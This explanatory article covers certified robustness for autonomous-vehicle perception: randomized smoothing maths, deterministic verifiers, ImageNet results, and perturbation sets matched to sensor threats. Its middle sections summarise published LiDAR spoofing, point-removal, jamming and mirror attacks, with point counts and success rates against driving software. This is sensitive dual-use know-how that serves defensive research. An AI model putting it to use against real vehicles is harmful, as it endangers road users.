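# Certifying perception for autonomous driving: robustness guarantees for cameras, LiDAR point clouds and sensor fusion

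## How a robustness certificate is computed for an image classifier

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same, or stays within a stated bound, for every input in a defined set of altered inputs, called the perturbation set. Researchers developed these proofs for image classifiers, which are networks that assign one label to each picture. An automated vehicle's software also has to find many objects at once, locate each of them in three dimensions, and work from several kinds of sensor data.

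The perception system is the part of the software that does this. A camera produces an image, a rectangular grid of pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and turns each return into a point in space. One scan produces a point cloud, an unordered set of points whose number varies from scan to scan. A camera captures colour and texture, including the state of a traffic light, but gives distance only indirectly. LiDAR measures distance directly but may return only a few points from a distant pedestrian.

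A neural network called a detector turns these data into 3D boxes. Each box has a label such as "car" or "cyclist", a position, a length, width and height, a heading and a confidence score. Many systems use sensor fusion, which combines camera and LiDAR data into one prediction. The boxes then go to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. In this kind of design, the planner uses the boxes and not the raw images, so it plans as if a car without a box isn't there, and a box two metres out of place makes it plan for a car in the wrong lane.

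### Adversarial perturbations and the defences that failed

A classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a human. The difference between the two images is an adversarial perturbation, a small change that an attacker computes to alter the classifier's output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes such perturbations as the worst case of ordinary noise. They take little computation to find, but they rarely arise by chance unless they are large. They can also displace or collapse an object detector's bounding boxes.

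An obvious remedy is to train on such examples. Adversarial training looks for a damaging perturbation around each training image and adjusts the network to withstand it. Because the search is approximate, the training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and engineers can check the result only with attacks they already know. Other defences cleaned the image before classification or tried to flag suspicious inputs. Brau and colleagues report that all these defences held up against the attacks of their day until somebody tuned those attacks better or found a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had already pointed out that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing.

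A certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but none larger. It establishes only that the output is stable, so a network that confidently mislabels an image can still carry a valid certificate for the wrong label, as Brau and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore count certificates only on test images that the model labels correctly.

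### Measuring perturbations and accuracy

A perturbation can be written as a list of changes, one for each colour value in the image, and its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. If an attacker raises one value by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, the L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L∞ norm is 0.4. Each norm suits a different attack. A sticker on a road sign completely changes a limited number of pixels, so its L0 norm is small relative to the size of the image and its L∞ norm is large. Faint noise over the whole image has a tiny L∞ norm and the largest possible L0 norm.

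The certified radius of an input is the largest distance, in the chosen norm, within which a method proves the prediction constant. Over a whole test set, researchers report three figures:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly.
- Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.
- Empirical accuracy at radius r is the share that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched for a perturbation no larger than r.

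The aim is to find the share of images that the model labels correctly under every perturbation up to r. Nobody can compute this share directly for a large network, but certified and empirical accuracy bound it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because every image it counts withstands all perturbations up to r. Empirical accuracy is an upper bound because every successful attack provides a counterexample. If 64 of 100 test images are certified and an attack fails on 75, the true share lies between 64% and 75%, and the status of 11 images is unknown. A stronger attack may lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof may raise the lower one. The bounds hold only if both figures refer to the same model, images and perturbation set.

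The gap between certified and empirical accuracy can be wide for reasons largely unrelated to the model's actual weakness. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of the gap on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, to the proof being loose. The usual certificate does not use information about how smoothly the underlying network responds to its input. An estimate that includes this information comes closer to the empirical accuracy, but the paper offers it as an explanation of the gap, not as an exact guarantee.

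### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing made certificates possible for full-size photographs without requiring any analysis of the network's internals. It builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one, called the base model. For a given image, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base model gives most often to copies of the image with random noise added. Lécuyer and colleagues first proposed this construction and proved a looser guarantee for it, using inequalities from data privacy theory. Cohen and colleagues proved the exact guarantee in 2019.

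1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy, add an independent random number to every colour value, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Run a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the original experiments, through the base model. The most frequent label becomes the candidate.
3. Run a fresh and much larger batch, 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate. The fresh batch prevents the choice of candidate from flattering the count.
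4. Compute from the count a lower confidence bound p on the true probability that the base model gives a noisy copy this label. The experiments allow an error probability α of 0.001, so the bound exceeds the true probability at most once in a thousand runs.
5. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the label together with the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), measured in the L2 norm.

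Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). It converts a share of the area under a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The theorem also has a more general form, R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), in which q is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label. The procedure above assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to one rival label, so it sets q to 1 − p and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

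The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. All that is known about the base model is that it gives the candidate label to at least a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the function that meets this condition and loses the most votes in the shift. Using an argument close to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, they show that this function has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, so the shift moves the cloud straight towards the boundary. After the shift, the candidate's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p), and any real network that meets the condition keeps at least this share.

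The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, size or training, so the method works with networks far too large to analyse. The result is also tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base model with the same vote shares at the original image whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the base model than its vote shares.

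### A worked example

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise level σ is 0.5, and all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The lower bound on that label's probability is then α^(1/n), here 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. It is below 1 because even a unanimous vote does not show that the probability is 1. Φ⁻¹ of this bound is about 3.81, so R is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the attacker spreads a perturbation of length 1.9 evenly across them, each value changes by 1.9/√150,528, or about 0.005. This is about 1.25 levels on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, far below what a viewer would notice. The attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white, which changes three values by 1 and gives a perturbation of length √3, or about 1.73. Changing two pixels this way gives a length of √6, or about 2.45,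 which is outside the certificate.

This is the best case for the chosen settings, and the radius is still modest. It does not cover the sticker on the road sign, and defences against such patches require different proofs. Using more copies helps little, since a million unanimous votes would raise the radius only from 1.9 to about 2.2. The radius drops quickly when the winner gets fewer votes, to about 1.1 with 99,000 out of 100,000 and about 0.4 with 80,000. With 50,400 votes, the lower bound falls just short of one half, so the procedure abstains.

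At σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 194, a hundred times the certified radius, and the noisy copy looks heavily speckled. Cohen and colleagues describe the random noise as drowning out the adversarial change. Raising σ enlarges the radius for a given vote share, but it also destroys detail that the base model needs, so the votes spread over more classes. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

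Predicting a label without a certificate needs fewer copies of the image than certification does. On unattacked ImageNet images, the prediction procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a perturbation slightly smaller than R to bring the vote close to a tie. The theorem guarantees that the true majority label stays the same, but the sampled vote can no longer establish it, so the procedure abstains at a high rate.

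### Deterministic alternatives

Bound propagation computes a certificate without random votes. It starts with the whole perturbation set, such as the interval in which each colour value may lie, and computes for each layer of the network a region that is certain to contain every value the altered inputs could produce. If the predicted label's lowest score in the output region exceeds the highest score of every other label, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction, and the guarantee has no error probability. However, the regions are too large because they also include values that no altered input could produce. Suppose two neurons always hold the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic does not track that the two values are equal, so it returns the range from −1 to 1. In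 a deep network this excess accumulates until the score ranges overlap, and the method then cannot certify even predictions that are robust.

Exact methods avoid this slack but take too long on large networks. For networks with ReLU activations, units that replace negative values with zero, exact verification is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can need exponentially growing time in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that no layer-by-layer method had been feasible on networks large enough for ImageNet. Training a network to suit the verifier makes its robustness easier to prove but weakens the network. In Cohen and colleagues' comparison, the strongest competing method constrained its networks so heavily that many filters typically shrank to zero. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still considered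 approximate verifiers too slow for real-time systems.

A newer deterministic approach builds the guarantee into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Designers restrict every layer to a constant of at most 1, which means the whole network also has a constant of at most 1. The certified L2 radius is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · L, which takes a single ordinary pass to compute. With L = 1, scores of 3.1 and 2.4 give a certified radius of about 0.5. The restriction reduces accuracy and rules out some of the most successful components. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

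### Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 to 2026

ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, is the usual test of whether a method scales. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of its images, at 110 seconds each on a graphics card of the time, and reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. (Their table credits the 19% to σ = 0.5. By their own formula, 100,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.9, so a higher noise level presumably produced the figure.)

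Most of the progress since then has come from better base models. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) repeats the standard selling point, derived from the theorem, that smoothing applies to any classifier without modification.

But a certificate is useful only if the base model recognises noisy images, and a classifier trained on clean photographs does that badly. Cohen and colleagues trained their base model on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of a ready-made classifier. The same proof applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model.

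*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise. The method adds noise to the picture, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. Without retraining either model, it reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best for any method.

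*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, by Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), appears to report the highest certified accuracies for smoothing from 2025 and 2026. They observed that the diffusion model misestimates the noise it has to remove, and that the leftover error produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They therefore search for the noise that most misleads the classifier after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting images. This raised certified accuracy to 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0.

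Those numbers come from only 100 test images. The standard error at 74% is more than four points, so the improvement over the 2022 figure of 71% could be due to chance. Using 10,000 noisy copies per image also limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ. A model with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius beyond 1.6, so the results for radii of 2.0 and above come from a model with a larger σ, whose clean accuracy is 68% instead of 79%. No single model achieves the whole row of figures in the table below. Even the model with 79% loses some clean accuracy to smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives 88.6% for an unsmoothed classifier of the same family, though that classifier is larger.

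Among deterministic methods, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best ImageNet results found for these two years. Its networks have up to two billion parameters and use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and so keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. The largest model has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison. A separate model, trained for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius.

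| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (L2 norm) | Guarantee | r = 0.14 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | probabilistic | – | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | probabilistic | – | 71% | – | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | probabilistic | – | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | deterministic | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

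At radius 1.0, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many images as the Lipschitz network, but it needs thousands of passes instead of one, and its guarantee has a probability of error that the Lipschitz guarantee does not. Several groups have tried to reduce the computation smoothing requires. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, fix the desired radius in advance and draw more copies only for images that remain undecided, which cuts the number of samples by a factor of up to 55. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times as fast certification and higher certified accuracy. The method calculates the effect of the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network, so its radii depend on the quality of that approximation and are not directly comparable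 with radii from counted votes.

### What the method assumes about its input and output

Smoothing works with any network, but it assumes that the original and altered inputs are the same size. Every image in the benchmark reaches the classifier as 150,528 numbers, so the distance between an original and its altered version can be calculated from the differences between corresponding numbers. An attacker can change these numbers but cannot add or remove any. The assumption can fail for a LiDAR scan, because an attacker who adds false points makes the list of points longer.

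The numbers also come in a fixed order, so the red value in the top left corner of one image corresponds to the red value in the top left corner of the other. Points in a cloud have no natural order, so an entry-by-entry comparison can show a large difference between two lists that describe the same scene.

The vote requires each output to be one label from a finite list. Among 100,000 votes spread over 1,000 categories, some label gets the most votes, and its share has a clear meaning. A detector may return five boxes for one noisy copy and six for the next, with every corner in a slightly different place, so that no two outputs agree and there is no majority to count. The pipeline of Carlini and colleagues does not address this problem. *Beyond Classification* (2025) notes that the original work considered only classification.

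Finally, a single σ works for the whole image because all colour values share one scale, so a disturbance of 0.5 means the same thing in every channel and at every pixel. A LiDAR point's coordinates are in metres, but its reflection strength is not. Half a metre of noise in the coordinates would barely blur the outline of a lorry but would scatter the points on a pedestrian's leg beyond recognition.

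## Deciding what the certificate must cover: how attacks and weather change sensor data

Engineers have to choose the perturbation set, meaning the changes to sensor data that the certificate must cover, before they choose a certification method. Researchers working on photographs could use the L2 ball (every image within a given Euclidean distance of the original) largely because the mathematics is convenient. For autonomous driving, the right set depends on how the sensors work and how attackers and weather can change their data.

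### How a LiDAR scan forms

A LiDAR sensor fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times its return. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, and the direction and distance together give a point's three coordinates. The sensor also records the intensity of the returning light, so each point consists of four numbers. It repeats this measurement at successive angles until it has covered its field of view.

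Most early attack studies used the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor with 16 beams spread over a vertical angle of 30 degrees. Measurements of this sensor in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) imply that each beam fires about every 0.2 degrees of rotation, which allows up to 28,800 points per turn.

In a real LiDAR scan, many pulses produce no point. A pulse aimed at the sky never comes back, and one that hits a dark surface far away may return too weak to register. Sensors also commonly discard measurements at very short distances, where timing errors are large compared with the distance. If a pulse strikes two surfaces, such as the edge of a sign and the wall behind it, the usual setting on automated vehicles keeps only the stronger return.

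The beams leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread out as they travel, so an object twice as far away receives about a quarter as many. The table below gives rough counts for the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, for the VLP-16 and for the roof sensor behind the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from Waymo's vehicles. The Waymo sensor has 64 beams and a horizontal step of 0.136 degrees. The calculation assumes that its beams are evenly spaced over a vertical angle of 20 degrees.

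| Distance to the car | Points, VLP-16 | Points, Waymo roof sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 220 | about 2,000 |
| 30 m | about 25 | about 230 |
| 60 m | about 6 | about 60 |

These are upper estimates, since glass lets pulses through and some returns are lost. They roughly agree with the figure Sato and colleagues take from earlier studies, about 2,000 points for a car that fills 15 degrees of the view. A car of this width does so at about 7 metres.

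### Injected points

In a spoofing attack, an attacker outside the vehicle fires laser pulses at the LiDAR sensor, which registers them as reflections of its own light and records false distances. The sensor assigns each pulse it detects to the direction in which it is currently firing, so a false point always lies along one of its beams, and the attacker controls only how far along the beam the point appears.

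According to Sato and colleagues, the number of LiDAR points an attacker can control grew from about 10 in 2017 to 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. In the 60-point attack, Adv-LiDAR, Cao and colleagues searched for point patterns that a particular detector would mistake for an object. The attack placed a phantom obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of a vehicle running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives its success rate as 75%. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues used up to 200 points in an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector's internals.

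Both attacks could fake a nearby car with only 60 or 200 points, although a real one should have 2,000, because detectors have to recognise distant and half-hidden cars from a few dozen points. Later attacks injected enough points that they no longer needed to exploit this tolerance. In 2023, PLA-LiDAR replayed recorded scans of real objects with up to 4,200 points and caused false detections in 51% to 98% of cases on two older detectors. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car. Each point landed within about 10 centimetres of its intended place, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans. When they simulated this attack on five detectors, between 80% and 100% of the phantom cars succeeded, though they used a generous criterion that counted any overlap between a predicted box and the phantom as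 a success.

The same group later moved from the laboratory to a closed road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues projected a phantom wall in front of a car that carried an older 32-beam sensor and was travelling at 60 km/h. On average they injected 248 points when the car was 50 to 60 metres from the wall, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 410 in the last ten metres. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, a vehicle controlled by the open-source driving system Autoware stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

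These experiments used few detectors, most of them several years old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors, including recent ones that combine up to 32 successive scans, against simulated attacks on 195 driving sequences from the Waymo dataset. They injected 100 to 1,000 points copied from recorded vehicles and removed any that a real surface would have hidden. They counted an attack as successful only if a predicted box overlapped the phantom vehicle with an IoU (the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover) of at least 0.7. Success rates ranged from 7% with few points to 54% with 500 to 1,000 points. The stricter criterion probably explains part of the difference from the earlier figures. Nobody has yet repeated the benchmark with real spoofing hardware, which Zhang and colleagues list as future work.

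Detectors with better scores on ordinary data tended to accept more phantoms. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a common training technique in which engineers copy objects from one scan and paste them into another, often without regard to what the sensor could have seen. A detector trained this way learns to treat pasted objects as real. Their evidence is indirect. When they gave one detector a memory of earlier observations, it withstood removal attacks better but was slightly worse at rejecting phantoms, which suggests that a lack of context wasn't the cause.

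The usual accuracy score barely reflects any of this. The detector that accepted 54% of the phantoms scored 74.4 on unaltered data and 74.1 under that attack. The score is an average over all objects in all scans, so one extra car per scan hardly changes it.

### Removed points

Attackers can also make a real object disappear by moving its points or removing them from the data. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumes an attacker who can spoof up to 200 points within 10 degrees and who moves an object's points backwards until they lie outside its box, leaving the number of points unchanged. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) instead spoofed points at distances below the sensor's minimum, so the sensor discarded them. The genuine reflections were lost too, because the sensor gave priority to the false ones. Sato and colleagues put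 the capability of this attack at about 4,000 points, enough to erase a pedestrian.

In high-frequency removal, the attacker floods the sensor with pulses without following its firing pattern. Some points vanish and the rest scatter to random distances along their beams. Sato and colleagues hid five real cars from Apollo's detector this way for more than ten seconds. In the 2025 road tests, the attack hid a pedestrian from a vehicle approaching at 60 km/h in at least 96% of scans until the vehicle was 20 metres away, about its braking distance without reaction time. At closer range, it hid the pedestrian in 85% of scans. Results within the last ten metres mean little because the detector found the pedestrian only half the time there even without an attack. In a slower test, the attack caused a vehicle to hit an inflatable mock car that it normally stopped 7 metres short of.

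Partial removal is much less effective than complete removal. In the road tests, the attack seemed to hide the pedestrian reliably only when it removed at least 95% of the points. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. When the attack removed every point in a sector 20 degrees wide, the nine detectors missed the target in 94% to 100% of cases. In sectors of 50 and 60 degrees, the attack removed only 90% of the points, and the detectors missed the target in 50% to 77% of cases. By the calculation above, a car at 10 metres that loses 90% of its points still has about 200, nearly as many as a car at 30 metres with none removed.

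Detectors that combine several scans had some protection, though less than their design might suggest. In one that takes four scans at a time, removing a 40-degree sector from the newest scan raised the miss rate from zero to about 47%, and removing it from all four raised the rate to about 90%. When a clean scan then arrived, the rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three scans were still corrupted. A certificate's perturbation set therefore has to cover all the scans in the detector's input. An attacker who can alter 500 points per scan can alter 2,000 points of a four-scan input.

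Some removal attacks use electromagnetic interference instead of light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used it to disturb five commercial sensors. They hid objects, injected more than 16,000 false points into a VLP-16, and switched off two of the sensor models.

Whether a missed object leads to a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a review that follows sensor attacks through to the vehicle's behaviour, lists several conditions under which removing an object from the sensor data causes a collision. The attack has to persist over many scans at close range, and the fusion software has to give LiDAR more weight than the other sensors.

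### What newer sensors prevent

Manufacturers have added two features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and both also make spoofing harder. Timing randomisation varies when the sensor fires, so an attacker can't predict the moment and the false points land at scattered distances. Sato and colleagues measured a typical scatter of 1.5 metres on the Robosense Helios and 26 metres on the Livox Horizon. Pulse fingerprinting is a simple code in which the sensor sends two pulses with a particular gap and ignores returns that lack it. On the Hesai XT32, which has this feature, the researchers could inject only 113 false points. They measured injection on seven sensors and could draw a chosen shape only on the old VLP-16.

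How much this helps depends on the detector's training data. When Sato and colleagues simulated the scatter of five randomising sensors, the average success rate of phantom cars against detectors trained on the KITTI dataset fell to 16% to 34%. They also compared versions of one network, PointPillars, trained on different driving datasets. Phantoms succeeded 16% of the time against the version trained on Waymo data and 100% of the time against the version trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes version had learned to detect a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect distant cars but also makes it easy to fool.

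Fingerprinting has the opposite weakness. In the same simulations, limiting the attacker to about 100 randomly chosen points cut the success of removal attacks by 63% on average but of injection attacks by only 3%. Deleting 100 points from a car that has 2,000 does little to hide it, while 100 injected points can still make the detector report a car that isn't there.

By 2025 the same researchers had largely overcome fingerprinting as a defence against point removal, using an attack concentrated on the moments when the sensor scans the target. It removed 96% of the XT32's points in a window 20 degrees wide, and a detector missed a car 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. Widening the window to 60 degrees reduced removal to 38% of points. Their road tests with a second fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai AT128, are harder to interpret because, even without an attack, the detector found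 the pedestrian only about half the time at 10 to 40 metres. Beyond 50 metres, the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack, but in the 60 km/h tests the attack hid the pedestrian every time.

A longer code would be harder to imitate, but it would need more pulses and so more laser power, which eye-safety limits restrict. Other countermeasures work on the recorded data. Sato and colleagues note that a jammed scan has a conspicuous random pattern, and they suggest that a vehicle detect it and slow down. Recovering the lost objects is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that a jammed point cloud is close to random noise and no longer contains the structure needed to restore the scene. It therefore proposes reconstructing the scan from the full waveform, the record of returning light from which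 the sensor normally extracts only a distance.

### Mirrors, objects and stickers

An attacker can also change the scene without interfering with the sensor. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to make objects appear in LiDAR data or vanish from it, and triggered hazardous manoeuvres in Autoware. A mirror can deflect a pulse to another part of the scene, so the sensor either records that part in the wrong place or gets no return. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting should not help, because the returning light comes from the sensor itself.

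Other attackers design an object's shape to mislead the detector. The 2021 survey describes one such object that, placed on a car's roof, hid the whole car from a LiDAR detector with an 80% success rate. In the same year, Cao and colleagues extended the idea to vehicles with both cameras and LiDAR, using a printed object whose shape misleads both sensors at once. The resulting changes to pixels and points are linked because the same surface produces both.

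Cameras alone are vulnerable to printed patterns. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri of attacks on vision-based vehicles, includes stickers on traffic signs among the attacks that work in the physical world. Such a sticker may cover a small part of the image, but the change it makes is large in the L2 norm. If it fills 30 by 30 pixels and changes every colour value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation has a length of about 26, far beyond the radius of 1.9 that was the best case worked out for randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5.

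Results from research models may not carry over to production cars. A study of commercial sign-recognition systems presented in 2025 found attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against one function but didn't work in general, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. An important reason, according to the summary, is that commercial systems remember where they have seen a sign, so a sticker that hides the sign for a moment may have no effect if the system has already detected it.

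### Rain, snow, fog and miscalibration

Weather changes the same data as attacks do. Raindrops and snowflakes scatter light back to the sensor, creating stray points close to the vehicle. They also weaken the pulses that pass through, so distant objects return fewer points. Fog has both effects, but more evenly.

Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, simulated six kinds of corruption: rain, snow, missing points, extra points, random errors in the coordinates, and clutter scattered through the scene. They made one corrupted copy of each training scan, at the fourth of five severity levels, and trained detectors on both the clean and corrupted scans. They also made the detectors smaller and faster. Across two datasets and two detector designs, average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and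 penalises false boxes, rose by 4.03 points under corruption. The six corruptions don't include fog or miscalibration.

This result is empirical in the sense used for attacks. It applies only to the simulated raindrops that were tried, and a different shower of the same strength could produce a different score. A certificate would cover every arrangement of drops within its limits, but that may be more than the problem requires, since no one arranges raindrops to do the most damage. For weather, knowing how often a detector fails at a given rainfall rate may be more useful than a proof about the worst case.

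Miscalibration is an error in the vehicle's record of where a sensor sits and which way it points. If a LiDAR is turned half a degree from its recorded direction, an object 50 metres away appears 44 centimetres to one side. In a vehicle with sensor fusion, a pedestrian's LiDAR points may then be matched to camera pixels that show the background beside them. A single angle describes this rotation, even though it moves every point in the scan.

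### Matching each change to a perturbation set

Existing certificates use a few kinds of mathematical sets. An L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change. A point budget, used by methods such as PointGuard and PointCert, limits how many points may be added, deleted or modified, wherever they end up. A parameter range covers all rotations up to a given angle or all shifts up to a given distance. A patch set allows any change to the pixels inside a region of limited size.

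| Change to the sensor data | Closest perturbation set | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Small measurement errors in every value | L2 ball | Well |
| Phantom object in front of empty sky | Added points | Well, if the budget is large enough |
| Phantom object in front of a real surface | Modified points | Well, if the budget is large enough |
| Points pushed below the minimum distance | Deleted points | Well, if the budget is large enough |
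| Points moved behind an object or scattered by jamming | Modified and deleted points | By number only; the distances are far too large for an L2 ball |
| Mirror beside the road | Added, deleted and modified points | By number only; the set ignores the geometry of the reflection |
| Sensor turned or shifted from its recorded position | Rotation or shift parameter | Well |
| Sticker on a traffic sign | Image patch | Well, if the patch is large enough |
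| Printed object that misleads camera and LiDAR | **None** | A patch and a point budget can each cover half, but not the link between them |
| Rain and snow | **None** | A point budget covers light rain; intensities change as well |
| Fog | **None** | Would need a trusted physical model with visibility as its parameter |
| Sensor switched off | **None** | No input remains to compare |
| Data or detections that arrive late | **None** | The values may be correct but refer to an earlier moment |
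| False estimate of the vehicle's own position | **None** | The error lies outside the detector |

The two rows for phantom objects differ because a beam normally returns only one point. If a phantom stands in front of a wall, each false point replaces a point on the wall, so the total number of points in the scan doesn't change. A certificate for added points alone doesn't cover this attack. If the set allows additions and deletions but not modifications, 500 false points in front of a wall count as 500 additions and 500 deletions.

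In the last row, the attacker targets the software that locates the vehicle by comparing successive scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shifts the vehicle's estimated position by injecting moving patterns of points, and works even in streets and buildings with many distinctive features. The paper's countermeasure compares the estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which light cannot influence. A certificate for the object detector doesn't address this attack, because every box could be correct relative to the vehicle and still be in the wrong place on the map.

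The choice of set also affects how a given change is measured. An L2 ball with a radius of one metre allows an attacker to move one point by a metre, or 2,500 points by two centimetres each. Jamming may move hundreds of points by tens of metres, which puts it outside the ball. The half-degree calibration error is also outside. Although a single angle describes this error, its L2 norm is about 55 metres for a scan of 100,000 points at a typical distance of 20 metres.

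### Sets that are too large or too small

Choosing a very large set can weaken the certificate, because the proof has to hold for the worst member of the set, even if that member could never occur. For example, a budget of 100 added points usually allows them anywhere in space, including at angles where the sensor never fires or as solid surfaces floating behind an undamaged wall. If one of these arrangements would fool the detector, the certificate fails, even though no spoofer could produce it. The method must then either report a smaller certified size or blur the data more heavily, which reduces accuracy.

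Randomized smoothing with noise in all three coordinates has the same problem. Spoofing moves points only along their beams, so two thirds of the noise blurs a pedestrian's outline to protect against sideways movements that this attacker cannot make. Adding noise only to the measured distances would give a radius for changes in distance by the same formula. The beam directions would stay exact, which should give the base model a less distorted input. The certificate would no longer cover sensor rotation, which would need its own parameter range.

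The number of points on an object also limits what any method can certify. A car 60 metres ahead has about 60 points on the Waymo sensor. If those 60 beams would hit a wall when the car is absent, the scans with and without the car differ in 60 modified points. Changing 30 of them produces a scan that is within 30 modifications of both. A detector that was correct on both original scans and certified for 30 modified points on each would have to report both a car and no car for this halfway scan. The certified sizes for the two scans must therefore add up to less than 60, or less than six on the VLP-16, which has six points on the car.

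The strongest injection setting in ATLAS allows up to 1,000 points. By the same calculation, only cars closer than about 14 metres have more than 1,000 points. Beyond that distance, an attacker who may modify any 1,000 points can make a road with a car and an empty road produce identical scans, so no detector that is correct about the empty road can also be certified to detect the car. Telling the two apart requires data outside the attacker's control, such as a camera image or an earlier scan.

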